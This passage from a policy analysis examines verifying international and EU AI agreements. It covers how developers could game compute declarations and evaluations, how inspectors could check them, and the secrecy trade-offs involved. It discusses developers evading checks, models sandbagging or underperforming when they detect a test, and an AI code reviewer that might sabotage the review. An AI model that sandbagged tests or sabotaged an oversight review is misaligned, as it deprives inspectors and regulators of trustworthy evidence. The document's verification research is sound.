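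A larger difference is that training methods change over time. The rock at the Soviet test site stayed the same, so calibrating the site improved estimates of past tests as well as future ones. A reference run reflects a developer's methods only at the time of the run, so inspectors would have to repeat the runs regularly unless a research freeze kept those methods from changing.

AI inspectors would also start with much less accurate measurements. The Reagan administration rejected a method with an uncertainty factor of 2, while the scatter of 0.2 units assumed in the false-alarm calculations corresponds to a factor of about 11. Inspectors would have to reduce that scatter to about 0.06 units to match the accuracy that the administration found inadequate.

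## How declarations could be gamed and how inspectors could check them

The errors described so far were mostly unintentional. A developer who knows how the test works could also create errors on purpose, either by misreporting compute or by controlling which model the inspectors see and how well it performs. Inspectors would then need evidence that does not come from the declaration.

### How each manipulation changes the residual

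A developer can change the residual by altering either the declared compute or the score. The table uses the earlier invented example, in which ordinary methods produce a score of 50 with 10^24 FLOP and 60 with 10^25 FLOP.

| What the developer does | The truth | What inspectors see | Apparent multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understates compute | Ordinary methods, 10^25 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP, score 60 | 10 |
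| Overstates compute | Methods ten times as efficient, 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP, score 60 | 1 |
| Submits a weaker model | A better model exists that scores 60 with 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP, score 50 | 1 |
| Submits a model that underperforms when tested | The model can score 60 with 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP, score 50 | 1 |
| Withholds the model | Anything | No score | None |

A developer that declares less training compute than it used appears to have discovered a more efficient algorithm. Inspectors who trusted the declaration would search for that algorithm instead of the undeclared chips.

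A developer could hide an algorithmic advance by overstating its training compute, but a compute cap limits how far it can take this. Under the draft agreement's cap of 10^24 FLOP, the company in the example cannot declare 10^25 without admitting to an illegal run. It could instead use 10^23 FLOP to train a model that scores 50, and declare 10^24. The declaration would look normal because an ordinary model trained at the cap also scores 50. Under a cap, overstating compute can therefore fully hide an advance only in models no better than ordinary methods could legally produce, though the developer would still need only a tenth of the compute those methods require.

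Chip records are a further obstacle. To support a tenfold overstatement, the developer would need records of ten times as many chip-hours as the run took, and inspectors could ask what those chips were doing. (This could also be the purpose of the overstatement, since chips that supposedly trained the declared model would be free for undeclared work.)

A developer could also give inspectors a weaker model than the one it uses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests checking that the model's weights match those in use and running evaluations in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. According to the 2024 report, simple versions of this would probably be possible soon, but existing chips probably could not resist a well-resourced state. If the developer sells its model, inspectors can also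 test the public version, which has to be good enough to attract customers.

A model that does badly only when tested is harder to deal with. Erben and colleagues note that developers can train or prompt a model to underperform on benchmarks, which researchers call sandbagging. Models that can tell they are being tested may also underperform without anyone intending it, and Scher cites 2026 reports by Anthropic and Meta on this problem. Scher does not estimate how many points a model loses through test awareness, so inspectors cannot simply add them back.

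A developer could hide an algorithmic advance by making its model perform slightly worse on tests. A tenfold advance raises a model's score by about 0.39 units on the scale of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. If inspectors asked questions only about residuals above 0.26 units, the developer could avoid them by lowering the score by 0.13 units, a third of the gain. Inspectors could try to recover the lost performance by training the model briefly on similar tasks before testing it. But as Scher notes, nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do, so a low residual is weak evidence that there is no hidden advance when the developer had a reason to produce a low one.

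A company can avoid the test by withholding the model. A rule requiring companies to submit models before deployment would not cover a model used only for the company's own research. Chip records might still show a large training run that matches no submitted model.

### Incentives under a compute cap and a research ban

Under a rule that limits only compute, or that attaches extra duties to it as the EU does, a dishonest developer has a reason to understate how much it used. Overstating would only bring it closer to the limit. Understating raises the residual, but the developer can attribute that to a better algorithm, which would be legal and might earn it credit.

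These incentives reverse if research is banned but compute is not capped. A developer would then attract suspicion for no benefit by understating its compute, but overstating it or submitting a weaker model could help hide forbidden research. European inspectors should therefore be most suspicious of high residuals. For inspectors enforcing a research ban, a low residual is only weak evidence that a developer has complied.

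The draft agreement restricts both, so a violator might combine manipulations. A developer who secretly trained a model with 10^25 FLOP would declare 10^24 to stay within the cap, then weaken the submitted model so that its score matched the declared compute. The residual would then be near zero, and inspectors would need chip records or an informant to discover the run.

A flagged developer will tend to offer whichever explanation carries the smallest penalty. This might be a new algorithm in Europe, or distillation from an older, legal model under the draft agreement. Inspectors should ask for evidence even when the explanation is plausible.

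### What counts as training compute

If the counting rules are vague, a developer can change its total without lying. Training now involves many other models, such as teachers that supply examples, auxiliary models that grade answers, and earlier models that provide the starting parameters. Erben and colleagues propose to include computation by default and exclude it only if the answer to both of these questions is no:

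- Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
- Does it create inputs for training that depend on the current state of that model?

They illustrate the rule with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on the move took only 10^11. The rule would count the search because it depended on the program's current state. A formula that covered only the training step would miss more than 99 per cent of the total. Language models that learn by reinforcement also train on answers they have just written, and the rule would count the computation used to write them.

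| Activity | Treatment under the proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Counts |
| A model generating its own reinforcement-learning examples | Counts |
| A fixed teacher supplying probabilities for the student to imitate | The teacher's answering counts, but its training does not |
| An auxiliary model that learns together with the main one | Both its training and its use count |
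| Writing reusable synthetic text | Does not count |
| Abandoned experiments | Do not count |
| Merging separately trained versions into one model | The shared base counts once, plus each version's own training |
| Building a model from earlier models' parameters | Only the compute of the largest earlier model counts |

Synthetic data is the most obvious source of dispute. Erben and colleagues exclude the compute used to generate it because a developer can store the data and train other models on it, as with text written by people. But they acknowledge that Recital 111 of the AI Act would include this compute.

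Whether the total includes compute used to generate synthetic data can decide whether a model looks suspicious. Suppose a teacher model with 400 billion active parameters generated 1 trillion of the company's training tokens. Generating each token takes about two operations per parameter, or 8 × 10^23 FLOP for all of them. Including this raises the company's total from 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP and lowers its multiplier from 10 to 5.6. If the teacher generated ten answers for every one the company kept, the total becomes 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the multiplier falls to 1.1. Erben and colleagues cite this kind of filtering as one reason nobody can assign a standard amount of compute to a synthetic example.

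Under the paper's rule, a teacher model's computation counts if the teacher supplies probabilities during training, but not if it writes text in advance. A developer could therefore reduce its declared total by having the teacher write text beforehand instead of supplying probabilities.

Combining earlier models creates a larger gap. Erben and colleagues ask how to count compute when a developer joins ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model. Adding the models' training compute gives 10^26 FLOP, but their proposed rule gives only 10^25. They admit that the rule could hide compute, and would reconsider it if developers began to exploit it. The argument for the lower figure is that ten joined models are rarely ten times as capable as one. Inspectors need both figures for the test, because the difference alone could create a multiplier.

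The study would also let developers omit details of activities that together use less than 20 per cent of training compute, unless the regulator asks for them. This exemption suits this test badly, although it is sensible for a threshold that separates models by factors of ten. For example, the reasoning training behind OpenAI's o1 would probably have fallen below the limit, despite its large effect on capability.

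Low-precision arithmetic could cause a similar problem. Some experimental models replace most multiplications with much simpler operations. Erben and colleagues suggest that the usual compute estimate of 6 × N × D might then fall to as little as 0.16 × N × D, a figure they derive from energy savings. A developer who used that formula would declare about 38 times less compute and seem that much more efficient. Their annex avoids this by counting every operation equally, whatever its precision.

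Inspectors could settle many of these disputes by asking developers to list the excluded items separately, then calculating the residual with and without each item. They need to do the same for the reference models, which will be difficult for older models whose developers never disclosed how they produced their data.

### Checking the declared total

Suppose the company says that its model has 30 billion parameters and that it trained the model on 5.56 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives:

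6 × 30 billion × 5.56 trillion = 10^24 FLOP

The company also says it used 2,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and achieved 40 per cent of that speed on average. Together the chips would have performed 8 × 10^17 FLOP per second, so the run should have taken 1.25 million seconds, or about 14.5 days.

Data-centre records show that the chips were busy for 45 days. At the stated utilisation they would have performed 3.1 × 10^24 operations, about three times the declared total. There are several possible reasons:

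- The chips ran less efficiently than the company said. Utilisation would have to be only 13 per cent, while Erben and colleagues give a normal range of 20 to 60 per cent.
- The company spent the other 30 days on experiments, failed runs or unrelated work.
- The model received more training than the company declared.

If all the extra computation went into the model, its multiplier would fall from 10 to 3.2, and the run would have broken the draft agreement's cap. Hidden compute would explain about half of the ten-point residual, leaving the inspectors to explain the rest.

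Erben and colleagues recommend requiring both kinds of estimate from every provider. Across 23 models with both, the two estimates differed by an average factor of 1.4, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They would treat a gap of more than tenfold as implausible. That limit is much too loose for the proposed test, because a developer could explain away a multiplier of 10 without exceeding it. A threefold gap, more than two standard deviations above the average, is a good reason to ask for the records behind both figures.

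They also suggest combining the two estimates into one official total. The main text uses the geometric mean, which would give 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP here, while the annex recommends the harmonic mean, which would give 1.5 × 10^24. Averaging is reasonable when the errors in both estimates are honest, but if the developer falsified one figure, averaging lets it keep part of the benefit. Inspectors should therefore find out why the figures differ before averaging them.

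Agreement between the figures does not prove honesty either, as the DeepSeek case showed. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a provider's own figures cannot reliably detect fraud, and they propose two outside checks.

One check uses a training run's electricity consumption to estimate roughly how long the chips were working. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, caution that such coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. They might expose the 30 extra days in the example, but would be less useful for detecting a discrepancy of 20 per cent.

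Inspectors could also use records from cloud providers, which already track how many chips each customer uses and for how long. These records set an upper limit on the size of a run without revealing the customer's code. They are less convincing when the developer and the cloud provider belong to the same company, and a developer could split its work among several providers. Around three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so EU regulators would need foreign cooperation or voluntary disclosure.

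*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes compute accounting, in which a data-centre operator keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors verify a sample of the entries, and the operator shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. In the paper's example, 2,000 chips have 30.5 days of unexplained time, or about 1.5 million chip-hours, which is enough for another 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The accounts can never balance perfectly, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. According to the paper, a developer could hide forbidden work in this discrepancy.

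### Finding runs that nobody declared

Inspectors cannot find a training run in an unknown data centre by checking the accounts for known chips. To find such runs, Erben and colleagues suggest requiring cloud providers to identify their largest customers, as banks must do to prevent money laundering. Regulators could also map large clusters using company announcements, reports of chip sales and, as a last resort, satellite images and other intelligence. Wasil and colleagues also suggest using customs records, which might show more chips entering a region than its declared data centres need.

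Erben and colleagues also suggest spot checks that infer compute from benchmark scores for models that supposedly fall well below the EU threshold. These estimates can help inspectors decide where to look, but should not count as independent support for a suspicion that began with the same scores.

All these methods work best against large projects. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats large-scale use as thousands of AI chips running for several months. Many algorithmic innovations need far less hardware, so inspectors might search thoroughly, rule out hidden training compute, and still miss the research that produced a new method.

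### Steps after a flag

Inspectors should start with the cheapest and least intrusive checks. They can retest the model, confirm that it is the one in use, and recalculate the compute of both the declared model and the reference models. If the residual remains, they can ask for the developer's explanation and supporting records, then move on to code, data and retraining.

| Evidence | What it can help establish | Readiness | Main weakness |
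|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-use accounts | Whether the developer used more compute | Registers within a year, by a 2024 estimate | They cover only known chips |
| Review of training code | Whether the run used a new method | Possible now if inspectors have access | The submitted code may not be the code that ran |
| Proof of training data | Which data the developer used, and how much | Demonstrated on models of up to 1 billion parameters | It does not cover reinforcement learning |
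| Small retraining runs | Whether the declared method and data explain the score | Possible now | The benefit may change with scale |
| Records | When and how the developer found a method | Possible now | The developer writes and keeps them |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any of the possible causes | Close to ready | People may lie or stay silent |

Reviewing the training code, which the draft agreement would already require, is the most direct way to find a hidden algorithm. This review cannot help if the developer also trained the model on a secret cluster. Reviewers also need some assurance that the submitted code produced the model, which they could get by rerunning part of the code.

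AI systems could review the code and report only whether they found a violation. Scher warns that a developer might trick the reviewing system, that the system might not be good enough or might even sabotage the review, and that outsiders would have to confirm that it examined all the relevant code. Human auditors based at the company could reduce these risks. The United States has stationed full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978.

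### Proving which data a model learned from

Inspectors will find it hard to rule out better data and distillation, because a training program can look ordinary even when the data it reads is exceptional. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced a way to check a developer's account of that data. The developer gives inspectors the data, the code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

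Before training, the developer computes a digital fingerprint of the whole dataset and uses it to set the model's random starting parameters and the order of the data. Changing even one example would change the entire order, so it is very difficult to invent a different dataset afterwards that would produce the same model.

Inspectors then use the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just read. For each example they calculate:

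memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on the example

This value should jump at the checkpoint right after the model trained on the example. If it does not, the developer may have skipped the data or fabricated the checkpoint. Inspectors need to test only about 1 per cent of the data, and doing so added about 1.3 per cent to the cost of training in the experiments. They can also look for unusually large changes between checkpoints and repeat the suspicious parts of the run.

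Choi and colleagues tested this on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, trained on 8.8 billion tokens, and on published checkpoints of models with up to 1 billion parameters. In the GPT-2 experiments, the memorisation check exposed fabricated checkpoints and missing data. It could not detect data the developer had used but not declared, because inspectors cannot check for examples they have never seen. Repeating the affected part of the run revealed the undeclared data, even when it made up only 5 per cent of that part and came from a different source.

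A developer who added a modest amount of data in only a few places could still escape detection. The evidence also comes from very small runs. The GPT-2 model took about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP, about 150,000 times less than the run in the example. Choi and colleagues found that the memory effect grew stronger in larger models, which is encouraging, but somebody would have to confirm this near the cap.

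The most serious gap in proof of training data is reinforcement learning. The model produces its own examples as it learns, so a developer cannot fix the dataset in advance. Because reinforcement learning produced some of the largest recent gains, proof of training data would often leave the most suspicious part of a run unchecked.

Even a successful proof shows only which text the model was trained on. To detect distillation, inspectors would also need to know who or what wrote that text. Scher suggests using programs that recognise AI-written text, but finding such text would prove little, as the DeepSeek dispute showed. The teacher model's usage records would be better evidence, if its owner shared them.

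### Retraining with the declared method

Inspectors can test the developer's explanation by training small models themselves. The most informative test is to run both the declared method and the reference method on the declared data and on the reference data, which gives four models. If the declared method helps on both datasets, the gain probably comes from the algorithm. If both methods improve with the declared data, the cause is the data, which may include a teacher model's answers. If neither the method nor the data helps, the developer has left something out, and undeclared compute becomes more likely.

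A run of 10^22 FLOP would take the 2,000 chips in the example about three and a half hours. Inspectors could compare the losses of these models on the same text, which is much more precise than comparing benchmark scores.

A small-scale test could mislead inspectors if the declared method works better at scale. Suppose a new architecture has a multiplier of 10 at 10^24 FLOP, and its advantage grows as quickly as the Transformer's did over the LSTM. At 10^22 FLOP the multiplier would be only 1.7. Inspectors might conclude that the method could not explain the score and accuse an honest developer of hiding compute. Training models of several sizes would guard against this.

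Inspectors could also restart the original run from a saved checkpoint and repeat a short stretch at full size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2024 that a secure form of this would take one to five years to develop. Repeating a stretch would show whether the declared code and data led from one checkpoint to the next, but inspectors would still need the comparison with a reference method to measure how much compute the developer's method had saved.

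### Records and people

Scher would require high-risk organisations to keep meeting notes, code changes and logs of their computing work. Scher also suggests a cryptographically signed record of their software that auditors could check later. These records could show when a method first appeared, and therefore whether it predates a research ban.

Interviews can test whether the records are true. Inspectors could ask several researchers separately why the model improved, then compare their answers with the experiments on file. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff. Baker and colleagues consider interviews relatively simple to introduce, but their value depends on how well the people involved can lie.

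Whistleblowers may know about any of the possible causes, including those that leave no trace in the finished model. A US programme for reporting financial crime pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Wasil and colleagues describe a case in which three people shared $83 million after reporting misuse of customer funds at Merrill Lynch.

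Informants are probably more useful for finding hidden compute than hidden algorithms. A secret data centre needs builders, technicians and an electricity supply, whereas a handful of loyal researchers might keep a new method secret. Wasil and colleagues note that a violator could keep its organisation small or prevent staff from contacting inspectors. They suggest regular in-person meetings so that employees do not have to approach inspectors first.

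### The secrecy objection

Developers and governments will object that these checks expose what they most need to protect. Proof of training data requires the data, weights and code. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that in some futures this information might be as sensitive to a government as the location of its nuclear weapons.

Inspections could also spread the kind of method that the agreement was meant to suppress. A new algorithm may be simple enough to remember, so an inspector who finds one could carry it to a rival.

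A possible reply is to run the check on an isolated cluster that both sides trust. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could give inspectors only digital fingerprints of the data and weights, and load the full versions onto that cluster. The cluster would output only whether the declaration was true. But building one that rival governments both trust would be hard, and Baker and colleagues list trusted clusters among the infrastructure that still needs to be built before such checks can work.

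If inspectors lack the necessary hardware, the developer could also repeat part of the training on its own machines and save checkpoints more often, as Choi and colleagues propose. This would reduce the need to move the full run elsewhere, but inspectors would still have to verify some of the smaller steps between checkpoints.

If no secure cluster is available, governments can accept more intrusive inspections, in which inspectors read the code itself. This would not require years of research into confidential computing. A commercial regulator might obtain such access under a confidentiality agreement, but rival states would have more reason to refuse.

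A developer's refusal to answer inspectors is hard to interpret, because honest developers also have secrets to protect. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could make refusal itself a breach of procedure, or treat it as a sign of a more serious violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation. Either rule would be fairer if inspectors had first offered the developer a confidential way to answer.
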